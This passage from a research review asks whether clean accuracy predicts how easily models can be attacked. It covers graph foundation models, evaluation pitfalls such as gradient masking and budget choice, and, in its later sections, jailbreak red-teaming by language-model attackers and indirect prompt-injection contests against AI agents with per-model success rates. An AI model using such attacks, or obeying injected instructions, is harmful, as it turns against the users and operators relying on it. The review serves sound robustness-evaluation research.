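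The direct attacks affected the correlation so much because many of the cells where they succeeded completely had low headroom. Suppose, for example, that four cells have headrooms of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and realizable attacks on them have success rates of 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4. The Spearman correlation is zero. Now add two cells with headrooms of 0.05 and 0.10, where direct attacks succeed at rates of 1.00 and 0.98. The correlation becomes −0.71. If the attacks on those two cells are instead realizable ones, with success rates of 0.00 and 0.02, the correlation becomes +0.71.

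Kumar and Mishra repeated their analysis with realizable attacks only. They left out GFT, which had no realizable attack, and the edge-prediction cells with a recorded headroom of zero. The correlation over the remaining 21 cells was +0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.50 to +0.48. Including the edge-prediction cells changed it only to +0.02.

Their earlier test on held-out models could not have revealed this problem, because the cells used to fit the line always included at least six with direct attacks, whichever model they left out.

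The new result removes the evidence for the headroom rule, but it doesn't show that headroom has no effect. The interval extends well past a correlation of −0.4, which would be useful for a rough ranking. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the interval treats the 21 cells as independent even though nine of them come from GraphAny and share the same decoder and kind of attack.

Headroom did not consistently rank the datasets by attack success even within individual models, where differences between models cannot hide a pattern. Kumar and Mishra found a negative correlation within OpenGraph and GraphAny, but a positive one within AnyGraph and ZeroG. A permutation test, which compares the observed rankings with thousands of random reorderings within each model, gave a combined statistic of −0.23 and a p-value of 0.25, meaning that random orderings would produce a pattern at least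 that strong about a quarter of the time.

### OpenGraph on three citation networks

OpenGraph fits the headroom rule best. Its three datasets are Cora (seven classes), Citeseer (six) and PubMed (three). The 5%, 10% and 20% columns in the table show attack success when Kumar and Mishra's own attack can edit that share of the edges.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Headroom | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
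| Cora | 75% | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Citeseer | 60.7% | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| PubMed | 66.7% | 0.33 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.30 |

Headroom is clean accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. At 20%, attack success rises as headroom falls. Clean accuracy alone gives the wrong order, because OpenGraph is more accurate on PubMed than on Citeseer but loses a larger share of its correct predictions on PubMed. Subtracting the accuracy of guessing, which is a third on PubMed, gives the right order.

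Three datasets are very little evidence, though. They can be arranged in six orders, so a rule with no predictive value would get the right one a sixth of the time. Headroom's advantage over clean accuracy also depends on a single figure, the accuracy Kumar and Mishra measured on Citeseer. Xia and colleagues report accuracies of 75.0% on Cora, 72.2% on Citeseer and 68.7% on PubMed, and with those figures clean accuracy gives the right order too. The two sets of results differ mainly on Citeseer, where Kumar and Mishra's figure is 11.5 points lower.

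The order also depends on the attack budget. At budgets of 5% and 10%, the attack slightly improved accuracy on PubMed, so PubMed appeared to be the hardest dataset to attack even though it had the least headroom.

Other attacks did much more damage. Kumar and Mishra chose edges that would harm an ordinary graph network and then made the same edits to OpenGraph's input. The next table compares two of these attacks with Kumar and Mishra's own attack and with random edits, all with a budget of 20% of the edges.

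| Dataset | Kumar and Mishra's attack | Metattack | PGD | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Citeseer | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| PubMed | 0.30 | not tested | 0.63 | 0.06 |

On Cora, the paper's own attack did less damage than random edits, so the figure of 0.04 reflects a weak attack more than a robust model. The strongest attack on each dataset gives 0.25 for Cora, 0.26 for Citeseer and 0.63 for PubMed. This is still the order headroom predicts, but Cora and Citeseer now differ by only 0.01, although their headrooms differ by 0.17.

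Their attack could not accurately calculate how an edge edit would change OpenGraph's representation, because many of the patterns that OpenGraph extracts from the edges are almost equally strong, and a tiny edit can mix them in ways that are hard to predict. A version of the attack that estimated this mixing raised attack success to 0.15 with a tenth of the edges and 0.16 with a fifth.

### Gain read from the attack curve

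Gain correlated much more strongly with realizable attack success than headroom did. Kumar and Mishra estimated gain from the initial slope of the curve of attack success against budget. This fitted gain had a correlation of +0.72 with attack success across cells and +0.90 across the six models, while headroom had a correlation of only +0.20 across models.

Part of this agreement is circular, as Kumar and Mishra acknowledge, because the gain and the highest attack success come from the same curve. A curve that rises steeply at first is likely to end high, whatever the reason for the steep rise. For example, if the curve is a straight line that reaches 0.6 at the largest budget, its slope is 0.6 divided by that budget.

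The fitted gain also measures more than how far an attacker can move a representation. By the formula R(B) = F(κB), the initial slope of the curve is

κ × f(0),

where f(0) is the density of correctly classified inputs right at the decision boundary. Suppose two tasks both have a gain of 1. In one, 10% of the correctly classified inputs have margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and in the other 30% do. The initial slopes are 1 and 3, even though an attacker can move the inputs equally far in both tasks. The correlation of +0.72 therefore can't separate the effect of gain from the effect of having many small margins.

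The unit used for the attack budget can also change which model appears to have the higher gain. Suppose an edge attack reaches a success of 0.30 by editing 20% of the edges, and a feature attack reaches 0.50 by changing 25 values per node. The feature attack has a slope of 0.02 per value. The slope of the edge attack is higher (1.5) if its budget is a fraction of all edges, but lower (0.015) if it is a percentage.

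Kumar and Mishra tried to reduce the circularity by measuring the gain only at low budgets, leaving out the largest. When they again predicted attack success for held-out models, adding this gain to headroom lowered the average error from 0.29 to 0.26 and raised the correlation between predicted and actual values from 0.49 to 0.65. A few weak attacks may therefore help a tester predict the result of stronger ones, as they did for Cakiroglu and colleagues' video detectors. But this test still included the direct attacks, so it doesn't show how well the method works for realizable ones.

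### Gain read from the decoder

Kumar and Mishra also estimated gain without attacking the model. They calculated the decoder's local sensitivity L, the most its scores can change per unit of change in the representation. If m is the logit margin and S is the size of the representation, the smallest change that flips a prediction, as a share of S, should be about

m/(L × S).

With a margin of 2, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a representation of size 20, the ratio is 0.125, so a change of 12.5% of the representation's size should be enough to close the margin. With a representation of size 4, it would take a change of 62.5%. Kumar and Mishra prefer this unitless ratio for comparing models.

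They checked the estimate against the size of direct change that removed more than half of a model's correct predictions. The correlation was 0.65 over 11 cells, and the average error was 0.10. Without OpenGraph, the correlation fell to 0.53 and was no longer statistically significant. Nine of the 11 cells were ordinary graph networks, and the other two were the graph foundation models OpenGraph and GraphAny.

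OpenGraph had so much influence because its representation was unusually fragile. A change of only 12% of the representation's size was enough to change a prediction, compared with an average of 61% for the ordinary networks and 62% for GraphAny. The decoder's sensitivity was 0.81, lower than that of the ordinary networks, so it doesn't explain the fragility. OpenGraph's representations are large and its margins small, so a relatively small change can still cross the decision boundary. Kumar and Mishra also trained two simple classifiers on the same representation for Cora, and both were even easier to attack than OpenGraph's own decoder.

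The decoder estimate covers only half of what a realizable attack has to do. The attacker must first move the representation by editing the input, but editing a fifth of the edges shifts OpenGraph's representation by less than about 5% of its size, because the compression and smoothing steps weaken the effect. This is why OpenGraph has some of the lowest success rates for realizable attacks even though its representation is the most fragile of the models tested. The estimate would rank OpenGraph as the easiest to attack, so the estimate can't be used as independent support for the correlation of +0.72.

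Kumar and Mishra suggest that a decoder can also protect a model by not using part of the representation. If the decoder uses only d of the k independent directions in which the representation can change, a change in a random direction typically has √(d/k) times its full effect, so using 16 of 64 directions halves the effect. GraphAny's decoder uses nearly all of them, which is consistent with the high success rate of attacks on it. But an attacker who can compute the model's gradients can bypass this protection by targeting the directions the decoder uses.

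### When editing a class description changes nothing

A realizable attack can have zero gain, as it did on ZeroG's two social networks. Editing a class description affects every comparison with that class, so changing a few words can change the predictions for thousands of nodes. Such edits removed between 32% and 69% of ZeroG's correct predictions on the citation networks, but none on Instagram and Reddit, where ZeroG sorts users into two classes.

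The limit on word changes does not explain the low attack success. When Kumar and Mishra changed the class representations directly, attack success was still only 0.02 on one network and 0.003 on the other. Changing the users' representations raised it to 1.00 on both, but no edit to a class description can change those representations.

The small effect of directly changing the class representations is still surprising. Swapping the two classes' representations would reverse every prediction, so a model with 56.5% clean accuracy would fall to 43.5%, an attack success of 0.23. Either ZeroG was barely better than guessing on these networks, or the attack changed the representations less than a full swap would.

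A different attack on the same kind of task worked far better. *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ZeroG's accuracy on Instagram fell from 56.5% on clean data to 20.1% after an attacker added or removed up to ten edges for each user tested, an attack success of 0.64. These experiments used ZeroG's usual fine-tuning, which Kumar and Mishra had switched off, so the two results are not exactly comparable. But the difference is large, and because headroom is the same whichever part of the input the attacker edits, a single headroom figure cannot predict both a success of zero and a success of 0.64.

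### The same attacks on 13 models

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on six datasets that the models had not seen in training. Some of the models were graph neural networks, while others passed the graph to a large language model as text or as special tokens. One attack edited edges, and another used a language model to rewrite the text of up to 40% of the test nodes.

Four of the models have almost the same clean accuracy on Citeseer, so they have almost the same headroom. The table shows the share of correct predictions each lost, first under the strongest edge attack on Citeseer and then on average over all six datasets and three budgets. A negative figure means accuracy rose.

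| Model | Clean accuracy, Citeseer | Lost to edge edits, Citeseer | Average lost to edge edits | Average lost to rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroG | 52.7% | 30% | 40% | 8% |
| TEA-GLM | 53.0% | 3% | −5% | 21% |
| G1 | 53.5% | 14% | 2% | 22% |
| G2P2 | 53.8% | 28% | 10% | 4% |

ZeroG and G2P2 use graph neural networks, which combine each node with its neighbors, so false edges feed directly into their predictions. TEA-GLM and G1 rely on language models that also read the node's own text. False edges hardly affect their predictions, but rewritten text easily makes them wrong. The published figures for all 13 models yield a Spearman correlation of only 0.11 between clean accuracy on Citeseer and the share of correct predictions lost to the strongest edge attack.

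These results fit the idea that attack success depends on how strongly a model responds to the part of the input being edited. *TrustGLM* (2025) similarly reports that, among models that combine graphs with language models, those that rely more on text tend to be more vulnerable to text attacks. However, Zhang and colleagues chose their edge edits by attacking an ordinary graph neural network and then used the same edits on every model. This may exaggerate the difference between the two groups, because ZeroG and G2P2 resemble that network more than TEA-GLM does. An attack designed for TEA-GLM might do more damage.

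How much accuracy a model loses depends on the kind of damage, even without an attacker. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) added random noise to node features or deleted half the edges at random. OFA lost 12.0 points of accuracy to the noise and 5.9 to the missing edges, while UniGraph2, another graph foundation model, lost 5.2 and 1.4. The researchers recommend choosing a model based on which part of the data is likely to fail, not on clean accuracy.

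Zhang and colleagues' figures provide another test of whether headroom ranks the datasets by attack success for a single model. The table gives the Spearman correlation between headroom and the share of correct predictions lost to the strongest edge attack for the three graph neural networks that match nodes to class descriptions by similarity.

| Model | Correlation across six datasets |
|---|---|
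| ZeroG | −0.43 |
| GraphCLIP | +0.31 |
| G2P2 | +0.66 |

Of the three correlations, only ZeroG's has the sign the headroom rule predicts. None is statistically significant with six datasets, and the attacker could edit more edges in the denser graphs. Still, the sign varies from model to model, as it did in Kumar and Mishra's own results.

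## Can the choice of score, budget or attack create the correlation?

Clean accuracy and attack success correlate negatively in some studies, positively in others and not at all in the rest. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure vulnerability. The score, the budget, the attack and the sample of models can each create or hide a correlation.

### Dividing by clean accuracy

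Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, which tends to make the two rise together. Suppose two models have a clean accuracy of 40% and two have 80%. In each pair, an attack overturns 20% of one model's correct answers and 60% of the other's, so attack success is unrelated to clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is then 32% and 16% in the first pair and 64% and 32% in the second, and its correlation with clean accuracy is 0.69. If the clean accuracies were 85% and 90% instead, the correlation would be only 0.09. The effect matters most when clean accuracy varies widely, as it did across CLIP's 15 tasks.

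*RobustBlack* (2024) uses attack success instead of robust accuracy for this reason. But attack success is also biased. A 20-point drop in accuracy gives an attack success of 0.25 for a model with 80% clean accuracy and 0.50 for one with 40%. If every model lost 20 points, the most accurate would look the safest.

The bias reverses if an attack only destroys information and reduces the model's accuracy to chance. Attack success is then clean accuracy minus chance accuracy, divided by clean accuracy, and this ratio rises with clean accuracy. The table shows both cases for a task with two equally common classes.

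| Clean accuracy | Attack success if every model loses 20 points | Attack success if every model falls to guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.44 |

With 100 classes, the last column would change only from 0.98 to 0.99. An attacker who looks for wrong answers can push a model's accuracy below chance, so this limit doesn't apply to every attack.

Definitions of attack success differ too. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides the number of successful attacks by the number of correctly classified images when any wrong answer counts as success, but by the number of all images when the attacker wants one particular answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which AI system is safer are based on attack success rates that aren't comparable.

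Researchers should report both the attack success rate and the drop in accuracy in percentage points, and show how each changes with the attack budget. If the correlation with clean accuracy changes sign between the two scores, it probably comes from how the scores are calculated.

### Budgets and robustness curves

At a budget of zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, so the correlation is exactly 1. A tiny budget changes few answers, so robust accuracy stays close to clean accuracy. At a large budget, every ordinary model's robust accuracy falls to zero, so it can't be used to rank them.

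Even a very small budget can be large enough to make a model fail almost every time. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports attacks on two models that identify where a photograph was taken. Changes of one gray level reduced the share of correct first answers to 0.2% or less on every test set. Hoak and colleagues used small budgets for their 118 models, and the correlation between a benchmark score and robust accuracy still sometimes changed considerably with the budget.

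*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting the error rate under attack against the budget. This robustness curve starts at the clean error rate and rises as the budget grows. The paper also defined a margin curve, which starts at zero for every model because it counts every input whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was right.

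When two models' curves cross, as in the invented tasks C and D, which model looks more robust depends on the budget. The CIFAR-10 networks that Risse and colleagues tested changed order between budgets of 1 and 8 gray levels. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, also on CIFAR-10, a TRADES network is more accurate under attack than Mądry and colleagues' network at about 13 gray levels but less accurate at about 38.

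Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured how the rankings of 30 defended models changed with the budget. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places, although only one pair reversed order above the usual budget.

A model's ranking can also depend on the distance measure. The model that Scionis and colleagues ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ came 16th under ℓ2. Göpfert and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, switching from one distance to another only stretches or compresses the robustness curve. But the amount of stretching depends on the classifier, so Risse and colleagues could construct two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. If the decision boundary is curved, the shape of the robustness curve can change too.

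Testing at a single budget can also favor a model trained for that budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks bent near the budget used in training, possibly because training had moved the boundary just beyond that budget. Twelve of the 22 robustness papers they surveyed from three major conferences reported only one budget.

The same budget can also be a much harder test on one dataset than on another. In Risse and colleagues' samples, 8 gray levels is about 12% of the smallest ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes, but about 45% of the smallest distance between images of different traffic signs. A comparison of the two tasks at 8 gray levels therefore reflects how far apart the classes are as well as how weak the models are.

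Researchers sometimes summarize a whole robust-accuracy curve by its area, which avoids choosing a budget. But the area depends on clean accuracy, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. The area equals clean accuracy times the average flip budget of the correctly classified inputs. If that average is 4 gray levels for two models, the area is 3.6 for the one with 90% clean accuracy and 2.4 for the one with 60%. Scionis and colleagues' ranking index has the same problem, because it divides every model's area by the same number. Dividing each area by the model's own clean accuracy would remove this dependence.

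### Weak attacks

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* gives the clean accuracy of eight CIFAR-10 models and their accuracy under several attacks with a budget of 8 gray levels. The table shows Spearman correlations calculated from those figures. BIM is a many-step attack that closely resembles PGD. In the transferred version, the attacker computes the changes on a different model and applies them to the model being tested.

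| Attack | Clean and robust accuracy | Clean accuracy and attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred BIM | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| FGSM (one step) | 0.22 | −0.19 |
| BIM | −0.06 | 0.06 |

The more accurate models also have higher accuracy under the weakest attack, with a correlation of 0.76, mostly because they start higher. They don't lose a smaller share of their correct answers. Under BIM, the correlation disappears. The most accurate model, a combination of several networks, has 94.1% clean accuracy. Under FGSM, it matches Mądry and colleagues' network at 56.0%, but under BIM it falls to 12.2%, while their network gets 48.3%.

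A model can seem more robust because the tester used a weak implementation of an attack, even if that kind of attack is strong. Cinà and colleagues summarize a comparison of 102 attack implementations, which scored each by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks together. The self-adjusting version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, so two testers could run an attack with the same name and reach very different conclusions about a model's robustness.

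Trying more attacks on some models than on others also biases the comparison. If the score is the highest success rate of any attack, as in Kumar and Mishra's headroom test, extra attacks can raise it but never lower it.

### Masked gradients

An attack can also fail because the model's gradients are uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced it without retraining. They took a language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative and multiplied its logits by a large constant. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, but the model now gave nearly every answer a probability close to 100%, so an attacker trying word substitutions could hardly see which ones helped. Accuracy under one such attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%.

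Measured by the usual formula, attack success fell from 0.77 to 0.33, even though the same altered reviews would still fool the model. An attacker can undo most of the effect by scaling the logits back down before searching for altered reviews. Raina and colleagues found that some adversarial training methods accidentally make models overconfident in the same way.

Masking can create a false correlation between accuracy and robustness if the more accurate models are also more confident. Suppose four models have clean accuracies of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and a perfect attack would reduce each to 20% robust accuracy. If masking makes the tester's attack miss 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the vulnerable inputs, the measured robust accuracies are 20%, 26.5%, 34% and 42.5%. Clean accuracy then appears to predict the models' robustness ranking perfectly, even though all four are equally robust.

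This is plausible because ordinary training can produce the overconfidence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks that read marks on ballots. After training, they often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and their gradients rounded to zero, as Croce and Hein had warned. A modified loss restored a usable gradient.

A tester can check for masking by varying the attack. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* requires that accuracy under attack never rises as the budget grows, reaches about zero at a very large budget, and stays the same when the attack gets five times as many steps or three random starts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends increasing the budget until the attack succeeds on every input.

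A stronger safeguard is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs to account for the defense. Kumar and Mishra defended GraphAny by standardizing the values it works with, and attack success fell from 0.377 to 0.107. When they included the standardization in the attacker's gradient calculation, attack success rose to 0.391, slightly higher than without the defense.

Attack suites such as AutoAttack help because one method may succeed where another fails. But as Scionis and colleagues note, high robust accuracy under AutoAttack could still mean a strong defense or a weak attack. They built larger suites that look for the smallest successful change to each image. On 13 models they had not used to design the suites, the largest suite lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average under ℓ2, but did 0.2 points worse than AutoAttack under ℓ∞. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the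 best available gradient attacks for the usual ℓ∞ tests. We can conclude little about heavily masked models from either result, because Scionis and colleagues used only attacks that need gradients.

Changing the attack suite can still change the ranking of a varied set of models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares two attack protocols on a large collection of image classifiers. Robustness scores from the two protocols had a rank correlation of 0.64. The average score was 0.2 under the other protocol and 0.04 under AutoAttack, where almost all the models scored near zero.

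### What the average loss hides

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether the average loss during a PGD attack is a useful extra measure of robustness, using three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a 0–1 pixel scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
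|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. After the last step, the two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, even though their robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 differs by 60 points. Durgule concludes that average loss is a poor guide to robustness. However, Durgule measured these losses with a budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracy differs by only 2.3 points, so the networks were similar in both loss and robust accuracy at that budget.

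Average loss can still mislead, because the same average can go with different accuracies. In a task with two classes, a model is wrong when its loss on an input exceeds about 0.69. If ten inputs each have a loss of 0.5, the model classifies all ten correctly. If five have a loss of 0.05 and five have 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but the model gets half of them wrong.

Durgule found that steps to failure, the number of steps before the first wrong answer, separated the networks more clearly. The ordinary network usually failed after the first step, while the network trained at 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20. This measure keeps a result for each image instead of averaging the losses.

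The number of attack steps before the model fails doesn't measure an image's distance to the decision boundary. Each attack began by moving every pixel by a random amount within the budget. With 784 pixels, at least one almost certainly started near the limit, so failure at the first step doesn't mean a small change was enough. The number of steps also depends on the step size. Finding the smallest change that makes the model fail would give a more direct comparison.

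### How many independent results?

A Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level with eight independent models, but only about 0.45 with 20. Researchers can easily overstate the number of independent results by testing each model on several datasets and counting each model-dataset pair as a separate result.

Suppose a researcher tests five models on four datasets each. If each model gives almost the same result on all four, the 20 results contain little more information than five. A correlation of 0.45 would then be weak evidence, because with five independent results only a perfect correlation is significant.

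A bootstrap can account for this. The researcher repeatedly samples the results at random, with replacement, and recalculates the correlation each time. The middle 95% of these correlations gives an interval. Kumar and Mishra sampled individual model-dataset pairs, but a researcher can instead sample whole models, keeping each model's results together. This usually gives a wider interval when results from the same model are similar. The interval is rough when there are few models, because they allow few different samples (only 126 for five models).

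A leave-one-model-out test, like Kumar and Mishra's, checks whether the relationship helps predict how easily a new model can be attacked. Closely related models, such as two versions of the same pretrained network, should be left out together, or the test will be too easy.

Neither method corrects for mixing different groups, such as the realizable and direct attacks in Kumar and Mishra's headroom test. Researchers should calculate the correlation separately for each kind of attack, and for ordinary and adversarially trained models, before combining them.

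### A protocol for a fair test

The following steps would test whether clean accuracy predicts reachability while avoiding most of these problems:

1. Choose the models, tasks and kind of realizable attack before seeing any results. Analyze ordinary and adversarially trained models separately.
2. Run the same suite of attacks on every model with the same number of attempts. Include an attack that doesn't use gradients, and adapt the attacks to each model's defenses.
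3. Record the smallest successful change for each correctly classified input, and plot attack success from a budget of zero until every input fails.
4. Compare models at several budgets, such as those at which the median model loses a quarter, half and three-quarters of its correct answers.
5. Calculate the correlation of clean accuracy with both the absolute loss and attack success at each budget.
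6. Calculate intervals by resampling whole models, or whole tasks if the question is about tasks.
7. Predict the attack success of models left out of the fit, and compare the errors with those from guessing the average and from running a few cheap attacks.

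## Do more capable language models and game-playing systems resist attacks better?

Attacks on language models add or edit words, as in the text attacks on graph models, because a word can't be changed by two gray levels as a pixel can. The budget is therefore a number of edits, added tokens (words or pieces of words) or attempts. Many language models write free text instead of choosing from fixed classes. For these models, researchers replace clean accuracy with the share of tasks the model completes without an attack, or with a score on a test of general ability.

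### Larger text classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, stayed closest to the image experiments by turning language models into two-class classifiers. The models ranged from a Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion. The main attack added ten tokens to each text and used the model's gradients to improve them over several rounds.

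| Task | Model family | Clean accuracy, smallest | Clean accuracy, largest | Attack rounds | Attack success as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | Pythia | 86.1% | 95.5% | 10 | Falls from almost 100% to below 20% |
| Which word is longer? | Pythia | 87.6% | 96.0% | 2 | No clear change |
| Which reply is more harmless? | Qwen2.5 | 66.8% | 71.0% | 2 | Falls somewhat |
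| Which reply is more helpful? | Qwen2.5 | 67.0% | 71.0% | 2 | No clear change |

The first two tasks have similar clean accuracy at both ends of the range, but the attacks on them differed in strength. The last two are easier to compare fairly because the models and the number of attack rounds were the same and clean accuracy was almost the same, but larger models were harder to attack on only one of them. On a fifth task, detecting spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

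Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked texts. Five rounds of this training cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it in image classifiers. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach the same robustness, but they needed more computing power. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. No model reliably resisted attacks that put the tokens at the start.

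At every model size, doubling both sides' computing power helped the attacker more than the defender. This advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually benefit more if the trend continues.

### General ability and robustness benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether robustness benchmarks mostly measure general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the scores on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination is their capability score, and it accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the results.

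The table gives its Spearman correlation with six robustness benchmarks. On all six, a higher score means a safer model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide harmful content it would normally refuse.

| Benchmark | A model passes by | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, questions chosen to fool older models | answering correctly | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE, altered questions | answering correctly | 0.66 |
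| AdvGLUE++, stronger alterations | answering correctly | 0.46 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | not complying | −0.31 |
| TAP, jailbreaks written by a language model | not complying | −0.43 |
| GCG, jailbreaks found with gradients | not complying | −0.28 |

Ren and colleagues reused jailbreak prompts that attackers had developed on other models. The jailbreaks were fixed, like the questions, so this is not a contrast between fixed questions and attacks tailored to each model.

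The scoring is a more likely explanation. On the first three benchmarks, a model has to get the answer right, so the score includes its ordinary accuracy. Capability correlates at 0.62 with results on the original questions that AdvGLUE altered, about the same as with results on the altered versions. On the jailbreak benchmarks, a weak model can pass because it can't write a useful harmful answer. With 26 models, only the TAP correlation is statistically significant.

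Ren and colleagues did include one attack tailored to each model, running PGD on 63 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Clean accuracy correlated at −0.42 with robustness to pixel changes of up to 8 gray levels, but at 0.98 with accuracy on a fixed set of difficult, unaltered photographs. Among adversarially trained CIFAR networks, the correlation with robustness was positive. The ImageNet correlation may be negative because the 63 classifiers were trained against attacks of different strengths, and training against stronger attacks tends to lower clean accuracy.

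### When the attacker is also a language model

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that more capable models were harder to jailbreak. They removed the safety training from 22 language models, used those models to attack 29 targets, and counted a request as a successful jailbreak if any of up to 25 attempts worked. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

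If a and t are the attacker's and the target's scores, written as fractions, the typical relationship was

logit(attack success) = 1.73 × (logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79,

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An attacker that scores 60% would therefore succeed on about 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that scores 60% and 8% against one that scores 80%. A more capable target resists a given attacker better, but a developer can't assume that attackers will stay the same. If the attacker also improves to 80%, its success against the last target returns to 31%.

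Panfilov and colleagues cite the jailbreak results in *Safetywashing* as agreeing with their own. However, higher scores in *Safetywashing* mean safer models, so its negative correlations with capability mean that more capable models resisted jailbreaks less well, the opposite of what Panfilov and colleagues found. Their attackers also adjusted prompts to each target's replies, unlike the attacks in *Safetywashing*.

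Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their test scores predicted, probably because Meta had given them unusually heavy safety training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

### Public competitions against AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email or run commands. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while working for someone else.

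*Safetywashing* used old attacks, whereas participants in a public competition keep looking for new ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models 1.8 million times. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, including some against every model. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but there were many exceptions. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different robustness. On the leaderboard from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest, attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against a Llama model with 405 billion parameters and 6.5% of the time against one with 70 billion.

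*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest with 13 models and about 272,000 attack attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was −0.31. This is not statistically significant, since with 13 models a correlation has to reach about 0.55 in size. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

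These rates divide successes by all attempts, including clumsy ones, so they can make a model look safer than it is. The share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is a closer measure of reachability. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Gray Swan kept repeating the contest through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* give results from Gray Swan's benchmark for models available that July:

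| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models and the hardest to attack. But the gap in resistance between developers is larger than most gaps within a family. Opus 5 did slightly better than Fable 5 on this test, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall.

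### The same tasks with and without an attack

A science test is only a rough substitute for clean accuracy, because it covers different tasks from the ones under attack. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same 40 computing tasks with and without injected instructions. They scored each run with a language model, which judged the record of what the agent did, and with automatic checks for concrete results, such as an altered file.

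Three of the agents completed 92.5% of the tasks without an attack, according to the judge:

| Model | Attack success, judge | Attack success, automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% |

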